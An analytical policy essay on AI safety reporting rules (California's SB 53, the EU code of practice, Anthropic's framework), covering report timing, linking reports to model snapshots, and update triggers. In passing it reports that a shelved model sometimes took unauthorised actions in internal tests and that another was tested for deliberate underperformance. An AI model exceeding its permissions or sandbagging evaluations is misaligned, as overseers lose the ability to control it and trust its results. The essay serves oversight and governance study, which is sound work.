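| Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 | Three to six months | Capabilities, threats and safeguards | The public, with redactions | Anthropic can amend the policy |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring regular reports on internal use, but it calls for summaries of risk assessments and leaves their contents largely to the developer. Delaney and colleagues note that the statute sets no minimum standard for a company's plan to manage internal risks. A company with a modest plan could therefore submit a summary each quarter that covers little. The summaries are confidential, so customers and researchers cannot compare them with the company's public claims.

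Under the "reasonable schedule" clause, a developer with a fast-moving research programme might sensibly report every month, but another might argue that six months is reasonable because its public reports come out twice a year. The clause would be safer if it allowed only shorter intervals.

The EU code requires updates when something undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks, and sets the six-monthly interval in addition. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update in any of these situations:

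- The model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances", such as the tools it can use, have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model passes the code's "similarly safe or safer" test for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

The exemption for unchanged models saves pointless work, but if the AI Office receives nothing after six months, it cannot tell whether the company is exempt or late. A one-page dated statement that nothing had changed would settle the question. The exemption for a coming model has a similar weakness, because a launch can be delayed and the code sets no new date for the update if that happens.

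The six-monthly duty may seldom apply to the fastest developers. It covers only models that are among a signatory's most capable on the market, and if a company releases a much better model every four months, each older model may drop out of that group before its update is due. The AI Office would still receive frequent reports from such a company, because each new model needs its own. The schedule matters more for a company that keeps one model on sale for a year and steadily gives it new tools.

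Because the interval applies to models on the market, an internal model could go unreported as long as the company kept it internal. Delaney and colleagues argue that parts of the code still cover internal use. The code's definition of use includes use by the developer, and a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This forecast covers the same period as the ideal safety buffer. A regulator could compare it with the next report to see how well the company predicted its own progress.

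Anthropic's schedule is voluntary. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined capability levels and promised a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports. AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* says that Anthropic would publish them every three to six months and that outside experts would review them under certain conditions.

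The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It still provides for the reports and has sections on their timing, redactions and when outside reviewers get access. The public can read these reports, unlike California's summaries. But Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, and it can also revise the reporting deadlines. Some of the edits were minor, such as those in version 3.1, which Anthropic made after readers pointed out unclear language.

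### The objection that calendars ignore risk

The EU's drafters heard a direct objection to six-monthly reporting in early 2025. A two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, said the reports were "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation". Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025 and filed it in the German government's lobbying register, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

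Microsoft objected to a provision in the second draft that required companies to report whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. It wanted developers to update their frameworks and Model Reports when they judged that "major shifts in a model's risk profile" made it necessary. The same argument applies to the six-monthly Model Report in the final code, since a model's risk may not change in six months.

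Twelve digital-industry associations also wrote in an open letter that the third draft's reporting obligations were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

The final code addresses part of the objection. Besides the exemption for unchanged models, its introduction states that the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk, and that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours the remaining work takes. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of internal reporting to come from setting it up, but did not estimate its size.

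Microsoft's alternative lets a company report only when it deems it necessary, so a company can avoid reporting by not checking very hard whether a model's risk profile has shifted. Small changes can also add up without any one of them counting as a major shift. The objection is convincing against making engineers rewrite a long document every six months, but much less so against making a senior employee confirm on a fixed date that the company has checked and that the last report still holds.

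### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, the same day it released version 3.0 of its framework. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Before wide internal use, the company had set aside 24 hours to test the model for signs of misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend, and for deliberate underperformance. Outsiders learned of the February date from the system card, after the six weeks had passed.

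The table shows how each kind of rule applies to those dates. For the fixed schedules, it uses the worst case, that the previous report came out on the day internal use began. This is plausible because Anthropic had a Risk Report dated February 2026.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | 24 February | 0 |
| Within 14 days of internal use | 10 March | 14 |
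| On the day of the announcement | 7 April | 42 |
| One month after the announcement | 7 May | 72 |
| Every three months | 24 May | 89 |
| Every six months | 24 August | 181 |

In this case, the fixed schedules would have been slower than a release-day rule. Quarterly dates fall about 91 days apart. If they were unrelated to the model's timing, a 42-day period of internal use would have about a 46% chance of including one, and a three-week period about a 23% chance. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, so a quarterly schedule would have guaranteed at least one report in that time.

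Only the 14-day rule would certainly have produced a report during the six weeks. That report would have given a regulator four weeks' notice of a model with a large jump in hacking ability. It is less clear how the regulator could have used the notice. It might have asked about access controls or warned the makers of vulnerable software, but SB 53 gives California no general power to order a company to stop using a model internally. A public report in March would have been riskier, because spies and criminals could have learned from it that Anthropic had a model worth stealing before the company had finished securing it.

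The case also weakens the claim that release-day rules leave out unreleased models, since Anthropic published a system card for a model it had not made generally available. But it published the card when partners got access, and it could have used the model internally for another year without publishing anything.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release over safety concerns. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In the tests, the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do.

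If OpenAI never gives the model to outsiders, it never has to produce California's transparency report or the EU's Model Report. Even if OpenAI released a successor that shares much of the same training, the law would require a report only on the successor. A developer that finds a serious problem and holds its model back would therefore have to publish less than one that finds nothing and launches.

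SB 53's quarterly summaries might fill part of the gap, but only for the Office of Emergency Services. They cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the statute doesn't define internal use. Using the model to write code or run experiments would surely count, but if OpenAI's staff had only tested it, the company could argue that there was no use to assess.

The decision tree would give a clearer answer if OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra internally. A model that oversteps its permissions is harder to trust, so the finding would weaken any earlier argument about motive, and OpenAI would owe the regulator an update within 14 days. Delaney and colleagues also treat serious misalignment in one company's model as evidence of how hard the problem is for everyone, and want other developers to explain why they don't expect the same in their own models. Those developers can't do that properly unless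 they can find out what happened.

A special duty to publish a report on every shelved model could backfire, because a company might test less thoroughly if a bad result meant both losing the launch and publishing an embarrassing document. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar danger, that pressure to disclose internal practices could discourage companies from examining them closely. A quarterly report would reduce this problem because it would be due whether OpenAI released the model, shelved it or was still deciding.

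## Linking each report to a model version

A developer can publish a report on time and still leave readers unsure which model it describes. Developers give several models the same name, replace the model behind a name, and change the software around the model. If a report gives only the name, a customer who gets an alarming answer six months later cannot tell whether the published test results applied to the system that produced the answer.

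### Families, aliases and snapshots

The GPT-5 family includes a reasoning model, a chat model and cheaper "mini" and "nano" versions, so a safety result reported for "GPT-5" could have come from any of them.

Companies that build on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. Each request names the model by an alias or a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a page for these customers, lists one of each. OpenAI could point the alias, gpt-5, at a newer version. Customers can use the snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, to "lock in a specific version of the model".

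A model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot. Its successor, claude-sonnet-4-6, has the same name format, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that it is a snapshot and that any updated version will get a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name, gpt-6-astra, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases, so a customer can't tell which it is. In its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" but promises in the same entry to update it regularly.

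Product names cause similar trouble. When Anthropic released a much better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing the name, many software developers started calling it "Claude 3.6" to avoid confusion, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The murky state of frontier AI transparency*.

The longest example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Silent Updates*, an August 2026 study of how companies disclose changes to their models, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the API name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the first to 17 May 2024 and the tenth to 1 December 2025. Some of the changes were large. The June 2024 release raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 on one benchmark from 41.6% to 68.3%, and the March 2025 release raised its score on a mathematics competition from 39.6 to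 59.4. Two releases came a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name at an eleventh model, three months before the name was due to disappear.

DeepSeek announced each of these updates with a version and a date, but a company that wrote deepseek-chat into its software in May 2024 would have received every new model without changing its code. A safety report about "deepseek-chat" would have described the wrong model after as little as a week, and readers could have discovered this only by comparing the report's date with the log.

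DeepSeek has continued the practice under newer names. On 31 July 2026 it retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, and on 10 September it began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

### The system around the model

Even a true snapshot fixes only part of what a customer uses. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Safety classifiers, which are usually separate models, screen requests and answers. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and a router may send each request to one of several models. Developers can change any of these without changing the weights.

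Anthropic tells customers that the weights behind a model name are fixed but that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each word from the model's predictions) can change. It says the resulting differences in behaviour are occasional and minor. That may be right for most customers, but changing a classifier could greatly change the results of a jailbreak test. The new jailbreak-blocking system that Anthropic added to Fable 5 presumably had that effect.

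In March 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images and told customers that some uses "may now see improved quality", but it did not change the model's name. Anyone who had tested how GPT-5.4 handled dangerous images before 13 March had tested a slightly different system.

Linking a report to a model version is harder still when the model runs on a host, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs other developers' models for its own customers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on each. Hosts may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect the answers. Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not. Withdrawal dates can also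 differ. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives a medical example of why this matters to users. A doctor enters identical findings for two similar patients, one before an update to an AI system and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The same could happen on the same day at two hospitals that update their copies separately. The doctor cannot assume the newer version is more reliable, because updates sometimes make a system worse.

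AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, so a report on the underlying model may leave out most of the relevant system. Only four of 30 leading agents had formal safety documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. OpenAI (2026) took a reasonable approach in September, when it updated its GPT-6 Astra card with an appendix on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

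### What the scorecard found

Abraham and Bucknall tested how well outsiders can connect safety reports to the models companies serve. They scored nine developers that run their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics like version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four for hosts only.

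The table gives the results for developers that bear most directly on linking a report to a model.

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to fix a request to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog entries about the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
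| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| A central table from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| The name of the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match a served response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The count in the fifth row is uncertain because the paper gives it as "four of nine" in words but as 3/9 in the code beside them, and none of its printed tables includes the question. On either count, most of the nine don't document such changes.

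Seven developers also run chatbots, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Someone who sees a chatbot behave badly therefore cannot tell whether companies that use the API have the same problem. Six of the hosts met three of the four extra criteria, and another, Fireworks AI, met two.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not score the companies independently. The ranking therefore deserves little weight. OpenAI ranks first with 23 out of 37 points, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

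The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them. They also recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, with sources and dates, so a company that disagrees can point to what they missed. But they could look only at public material, so a zero means that outsiders cannot make the connection. The company may well have perfect internal records.

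The last row also reflects a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic a zero because nobody outside the company can confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match those it tested. However, Anthropic's model names are fixed, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. Readers can also select a model on Anthropic's Transparency Hub website and find its system card (Anthropic, 2026). A reader who trusts Anthropic's statements can therefore get from a model name to a report. The zero is fair as a test of verification, but it does not distinguish Anthropic from a developer that names only a model family.

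The study suggests that a lack of testing is not the main problem. Six of the nine developers publish safety comparisons between successive versions, which takes much more work than adding a snapshot's name to a report.

### What model changelogs leave out

Abraham and Bucknall found that companies record launches and price changes in some detail, but record changes to the behaviour of existing models much less consistently. This is unsurprising, because customers notice a new price on their bill. Safety researchers, however, need records of behaviour changes more than records of launches and prices.

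Between 5 May and 6 August 2026, OpenAI recorded four replacements of the model behind chat-latest in its log. Each entry has a date, but none identifies the snapshot or describes how its behaviour differs. A researcher whose results changed in late June could learn from the log only that OpenAI had replaced the model on 24 June. Some other entries are more informative. In February, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster and that its weights had not changed.

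Entries can also appear late or contain mistakes. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found a new DeepSeek model in service on 12 August but no obvious announcement of it. DeepSeek's entry is dated 13 August, though the time difference with China may explain this. In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as the name for its new R1 model, but wrote in the next sentence that customers could use that name to reach V3. The mistake, presumably a copying error, is still in the log.

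### The GPT-5 example

Suppose an auditor wants to check one of the safety scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5. Abraham and Bucknall chose this case because GPT-5 was among the best-documented models in their sample. Its system card was about forty pages long and gave scores for each category of harmful content.

In the card, OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The auditor cannot find a dated version of either name in the API, but does find gpt-5-2025-08-07. This is probably gpt-5-thinking, since it is a reasoning model and the only dated snapshot listed. But OpenAI's card does not link the two names, and the company could have run some tests on an earlier version and released a later one. If the auditor's score differs from the published one, the auditor cannot tell whether OpenAI's result was wrong or the tests were run on different models.

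The problem is worse for gpt-5-main, because OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* appears to list only gpt-5-chat-latest, and the model behind that name changes. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of gpt-5-main so that OpenAI could not change the model "out from under published results". The user also wanted assurance that OpenAI's hidden instructions would stay the same, but didn't need to see them.

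The auditor may also run out of time to repeat the tests. According to *GPT-5* (2026), a page on a personal website, OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders could not repeat the tests through OpenAI's API, even if OpenAI explained which snapshot the tests covered.

Abraham and Bucknall add that OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so the auditor cannot tell which version of the policy applied to the tested model. This seems a lesser problem, because a usage policy mostly governs what customers may do, and a single policy for all models is easier for them to follow. Not knowing the version matters mainly when a developer measures refusals against the policy and later changes what the policy forbids.

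### Four ways to make the link

The easiest remedy is for the developer to name the tested snapshot in the report, since its staff should already know which one they used. Naming it commits the developer to a specific claim and lets outsiders retest the same model for as long as they can access it, though it doesn't prove that the tests were sound. If gpt-5-thinking is gpt-5-2025-08-07, OpenAI could have fixed half of the problem in the GPT-5 example by saying so in one sentence.

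Customers who use aliases also need a table showing which snapshot each alias points to. Anthropic had one in its 2025 documentation, which explained that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Customers can also look up an alias automatically with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. A simple table shows only where each alias points now. Someone investigating an incident from March needs to know where the alias pointed in March, so the developer should keep the old rows, with the date and time of each change.

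A developer could also return a report identifier with every response. The customer's records would then show which edition of which report the developer says applied to each answer. This would be most useful where a router chooses between models, because a table cannot show which model handled a particular request. The identifier could also cover safeguards if the developer changed it whenever a classifier was replaced. The main drawback is that the developer would have to keep identifiers accurate in a constantly changing system, and a wrong identifier might be worse than none. The developer might also have to admit that some answers come from a configuration with no report.

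The most technical option is a content hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one digit of the file produces a different string, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes certain to be identical. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company they examined, and they argue that Replicate's system shows permanent links between tests and models are technically possible.

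They also write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. That claim is slightly too strong for a customer who only sees answers. The hash shows that two files match if the evaluator can compute it from both. A customer who receives a hash from a server still has to trust that the host is running the corresponding file. The hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so a classifier on another server could change without affecting the hash.

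Hashes could still be useful for closed models, because a developer could publish the hash of the tested weights without revealing the weights. A regulator or auditor with access to the company's computers could later compute the hash of the weights in service and compare the two. If the developer had substituted another model, its hash would not match the published one.

### Why a label is not verification

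A snapshot name, an alias table and a report identifier are all statements by the developer. If OpenAI's API labels a response gpt-5-2025-08-07, the customer has no independent evidence that this snapshot produced it. Even an honest developer can make mistakes. Someone can type the wrong name into a table, or an engineer can change a classifier without telling the team that maintains the report.

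Outsiders can look for mismatches by repeating the published tests. A large difference in scores would suggest that the model had changed, although different test settings could also explain it. A similar score would be weak evidence of a match, because two different models can easily do equally well on the same test.

Contracts may also hinder benchmarking. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers have terms that restrict it or could be read as restricting it. Cohere prohibits it outright, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

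The count of six may overstate the obstacle, because most academic researchers aren't building a rival to Claude. But a cautious university lawyer might not rely on that distinction. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. This seems sensible and would place little burden on honest developers.

Labels are still useful without verification. An inspector can use the company's records to confirm or refute a claim that certain scores came from a specific snapshot on specific dates, while a claim like "GPT-5 is safe enough" is harder to check. A developer that knowingly attached a report to the wrong model would also face legal risk in California, at least if the error misled people about catastrophic risk.

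### A minimal version header

A developer could put most of this information in a short header at the top of each report, with four fields:

- **Snapshot tested:** the exact name in the API, or an internal label if customers cannot use that version.
- **Snapshot released:** the exact name that customers can use, even if it is the same.
- **Safeguards:** on or off during the tests, with a version or date for the system prompt and classifiers.
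- **Test dates:** the first and last day of testing.

The safeguards field is necessary because a test with safeguards off measures what the model could do if the safeguards failed, while a test with them on measures what users can get from it. Readers who confuse the two may think a model is much safer or more dangerous than it is. A classifier's date or version number would give attackers little help, so security is a poor reason to leave it out.

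Existing standards give versions little attention. *AI Transparency Atlas* awards two points out of 100 for stating the model's version and one for describing how versions have progressed. But it also recommends publishing model documentation in a form that software can read, with the version as a core field. A header in that form would let customers check automatically whether the snapshot they use still matches the report.

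One header per report works only if every result comes from the same version, which is often not the case. For example, Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Anthropic would therefore need a separate header for each group of results.

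| Field | Results from the released model | Highest scores across several snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot tested | claude-opus-4-7 | An internal label for every snapshot included, with the highest scorer marked |
| Snapshot released | claude-opus-4-7 | claude-opus-4-7 |
| Safeguards | On or off, with versions | On or off for each snapshot |
| Test dates | First and last day | First and last day for each snapshot |

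Reporting the highest score makes sense because if the most capable internal version cannot do something dangerous, the released one probably can't either. But the score comes from a model that customers cannot use, so nobody outside the developer can reproduce it.

The highest score also tends to rise with the number of snapshots tested, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tests five equally capable snapshots and each score has a standard error of three percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 3.5 points above the true value. A reader who compared it with a single score for the previous model might see progress where there was none. Listing all the snapshots in the header would reveal the difference in how many were tested, and giving the released model's own score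 next to the maximum would largely solve the problem.

The header describes the system on the days of the tests, so the developer would still need a changelog for later changes to the prompt, classifiers and tools. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal on what should trigger disclosure would require companies to log such changes within a fixed period. Hosts would need to add their own entries. Microsoft, for instance, would have to record the content filter it puts around OpenAI's models, since OpenAI's header could describe only the version OpenAI tested.

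## Updates when the deployed model changes

A report that names the exact snapshot tested goes out of date as soon as the developer changes that snapshot or the software around it. Most changes don't justify a new report, because few people would read one for every adjusted prompt or filter. Any rule therefore needs a threshold for when a change requires an update, and California, the EU and Anthropic have each worded theirs differently.

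### What counts as a large enough change

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) don't include that phrase, and no official guidance appears to define it. A definition could still be added, because California's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that set the law's scope and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

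SB 53's wording favours a narrow reading of "modification". Its computing threshold includes computing used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that a modification means further training. SB 53 also refers only to a model, whereas an older California law on training data covers substantial modifications to an AI "system or service". A developer could argue that a new system prompt or filter modifies the service but not the model. The attorney general's best reply would be that SB 53 defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the filters around the weights.

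SB 53 lets each large developer set the test for substantial modification in its own framework. Because the developer must follow its framework, a vague test leaves it more room than a precise one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California and the EU, has no separate test for substantial modification. It explains when OpenAI will update a Model Report, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It also says OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. OpenAI could argue that these passages amount to a test, but they wouldn't help a reader in California predict which updates will lead to a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to state a test.

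Anthropic's outline sets the threshold at "a substantial and new capability". This is easier to apply than the phrase in California's statute because it depends on what the model can now do, but it omits some of the most worrying changes. Removing a safeguard adds no capability, and a model that becomes much better at finding software flaws may have gained nothing "new" if it could already find some. In December 2025, Anthropic summarised the same proposal as requiring updates "if models are substantially modified", which could cover a removed safeguard but is no clearer than California's wording.

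Measure 7.6 of the EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, has a different kind of threshold. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include these changes:

- further post-training, which is training after the main run that shapes how the model behaves
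- access to additional tools
- more inference compute, meaning the computing power the model uses to produce an answer
- new uses of the model, or new products that contain it

New evidence about an unchanged model can also require an update.

The EU threshold for an update depends on what the developer argued in its last report. Suppose a company argued that its model couldn't help much with a cyberattack because it had no way to run code. Giving the model a tool for running code would invalidate that argument. If the company had instead tested the model with such a tool and found it too weak to be dangerous, adding the tool would have little effect on its argument.

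The drawback is that a vague justification is hard to undermine. The code partly addresses this by requiring developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. Any of those conditions is a ground for an update if it occurs. But the developer writes the list, and the code doesn't define "materially".

OpenAI has also paraphrased one of the EU code's grounds more narrowly than the original. The code's example is a material change in how people use a model or build it into products. OpenAI's is, roughly, a change in use or integration that materially increases risk, so the company has to judge the risk before it decides whether to reassess it.

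### Finishing the report before the change goes live

The EU deadline for an update depends on whether the developer chose the change. If the developer discovers a problem, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, such as by adding a powerful tool, it must finish the report and the full risk assessment behind it before making the change available on the market.

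This could slow developers down considerably. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, although developers can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. If each of OpenAI's four replacements of the model behind chat-latest had needed a month of testing, the company would have spent most of its time waiting. That gives it a strong reason to conclude that a change isn't material.

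A developer has five business days after approving a report update to send it to the AI Office, and can ask for up to 15 more on the same good-faith terms that apply to a first report. Customers could therefore be using a new tool for several weeks before the AI Office sees the test results.

A greater weakness is that the developer decides whether a change is material and may do so on poor evidence. The code's standards of scientific rigour do not apply to the light evaluations that developers run between full assessments. If one of these evaluations misses a new capability, the developer has no reason to start the full assessment that might have found it.

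The code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models doesn't remove the duty to report a risky change. Besides the six-monthly update and the public summary, it excuses a developer only from some outside testing. To use it for a particular risk, the developer compares its model with a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the code came out or have completed a full assessment. The comparison has three conditions:

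1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer may ignore a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

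A changed model that truly meets all three conditions would seldom undermine the last report, so the exemption and the duty to update rarely conflict. They can conflict when a noisy benchmark makes an improved model look no better than the old one. The code requires developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, but doesn't specify how wide. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or to meet the code's requirements in full.

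### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall think that phrases like "material change" and "substantial modification" give developers too little guidance. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty, so that small changes can require little paperwork.

A capability trigger would require the developer to re-evaluate the model in full if a change moved its scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly altered how often it refused requests in a fixed set of safety tests, or gave it a new dangerous capability.

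A drift trigger would require the developer to update the model's documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted by more than a set amount. To measure the shift, a tester could turn the earlier and later answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare them. The tester could also count how often the model still produces answers in a required format.

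A component trigger would require the developer to publicly log any change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or inference compute within a fixed period. It would also cover changes to retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes.

The component trigger is the most practical because it requires no measurement, only a check of whether the company changed a component such as the system prompt. It also covers the many changes made outside the weights, where current rules are weakest.

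Outsiders could check the drift trigger by sending the same prompts to the API every week, but it is poorly suited to rare and dangerous requests. Suppose a developer loosens a classifier in a way that affects one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 5,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 61% chance of including none of the affected ones. A harmless change in how the model formats its answers, however, could easily set off the trigger.

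Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much. Any threshold would be partly arbitrary, since a model that gains 5.1 points on a benchmark is hardly more dangerous than one that gains 4.9. This isn't a strong objection to setting one, because otherwise each company would set its own in private.

A more serious problem is that developers could optimise for the reference tests. A company could keep its scores steady on the official set while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but concede that neither would remove the problem. They don't mention that a newly rotated test would have no earlier result to compare with, so the developer would have to keep the old snapshot available and run the new test on both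 versions.

The proposal is designed for models that a developer serves through its own API. It would be much harder to apply to a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can alter a copy. Abraham and Bucknall also expect developers to resist the proposal, since fixed triggers would cost money and expose companies to audits. They point out that aviation and medicine already have formal rules about which product changes require a new review.

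### Five changes under the rules

The table applies the four approaches to a model that already has a published report. The answers for California are uncertain because the statute does not define its key phrase.

| Change | SB 53 | Anthropic's outline | EU code | Three-part proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten system prompt | Probably no new report | No new card, unless the prompt adds a capability | Update if the change undermines the justification | Log entry, and more if tests show a shift |
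| Loosened safety classifier | Unclear | No new card | Update before launch if the justification relied on the classifier | Log entry, and re-evaluation if refusals change significantly |
| Web access added | Unclear | New card if the capability is substantial and new | Update before launch if the change undermines the justification | Log entry, and re-evaluation if scores pass the threshold |
| Compressed weights | Probably no new report | No new card | Update only if the change undermines the justification | Nothing unless tests show a shift |
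| Ten small updates | Depends on the baseline | No new card if none adds a substantial capability | Update once the total undermines the justification | Log entries for listed components; re-evaluation depends on the baseline |

The EU code requires a Model Report to contain the system prompt, so changing the prompt makes part of the report out of date. This alone doesn't oblige the developer to issue an update. A log entry seems enough for most rewrites, but if the new prompt tells the model to answer security questions more freely, the developer should repeat the relevant safety tests.

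When a developer loosens a classifier, users can get more out of the model even though its capabilities haven't changed. Rules about capability may not cover this kind of change, which is their main flaw. The EU code handles it well as long as the last report explained how much the developer relied on the classifier. The capability trigger might also work, because it covers refusals, but only if the developer tests the whole deployed system, since a test of the model alone would show no change.

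If a developer adds web access to a deployed model that it had already tested with a search tool, a short addendum could say that customers now have the tool and refer to the existing results. If it had tested the model without one, the old scores might be too low, and the developer would need to run new tests.

A model compressed to lower numerical precision is usually slightly less capable, so a rule about new capabilities wouldn't require the developer to report the change. But compression might weaken a model's refusals more than its abilities, and the developer won't know without testing. Abraham and Bucknall class compression as a change to the model itself, and their list of components doesn't include it. Adding it would take little effort. Hosts also sometimes compress models themselves, but SB 53 places the reporting duty on the developer.

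### Three successes in ten, then six

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had succeeded in 6 of 10. This looks like the kind of jump that a capability trigger should detect.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that this gap reflects a real difference in success rates. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both checkpoints had the same chance of success. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. Given 3 successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 out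 of 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05.

The result doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable either. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers making ten attempts with each would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. They would need about 50 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding it. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 40%, would take more than 350 attempts with each, and long simulated attacks are expensive.

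If a capability trigger requires a statistically significant increase, a developer can avoid meeting it by testing very little. One remedy is to require a minimum sample size, such as 50 attempts per version when the threshold is a rise of 30 points. The EU code lists large enough samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, but this standard applies to full assessments, not to the quick tests that may decide whether a full assessment happens.

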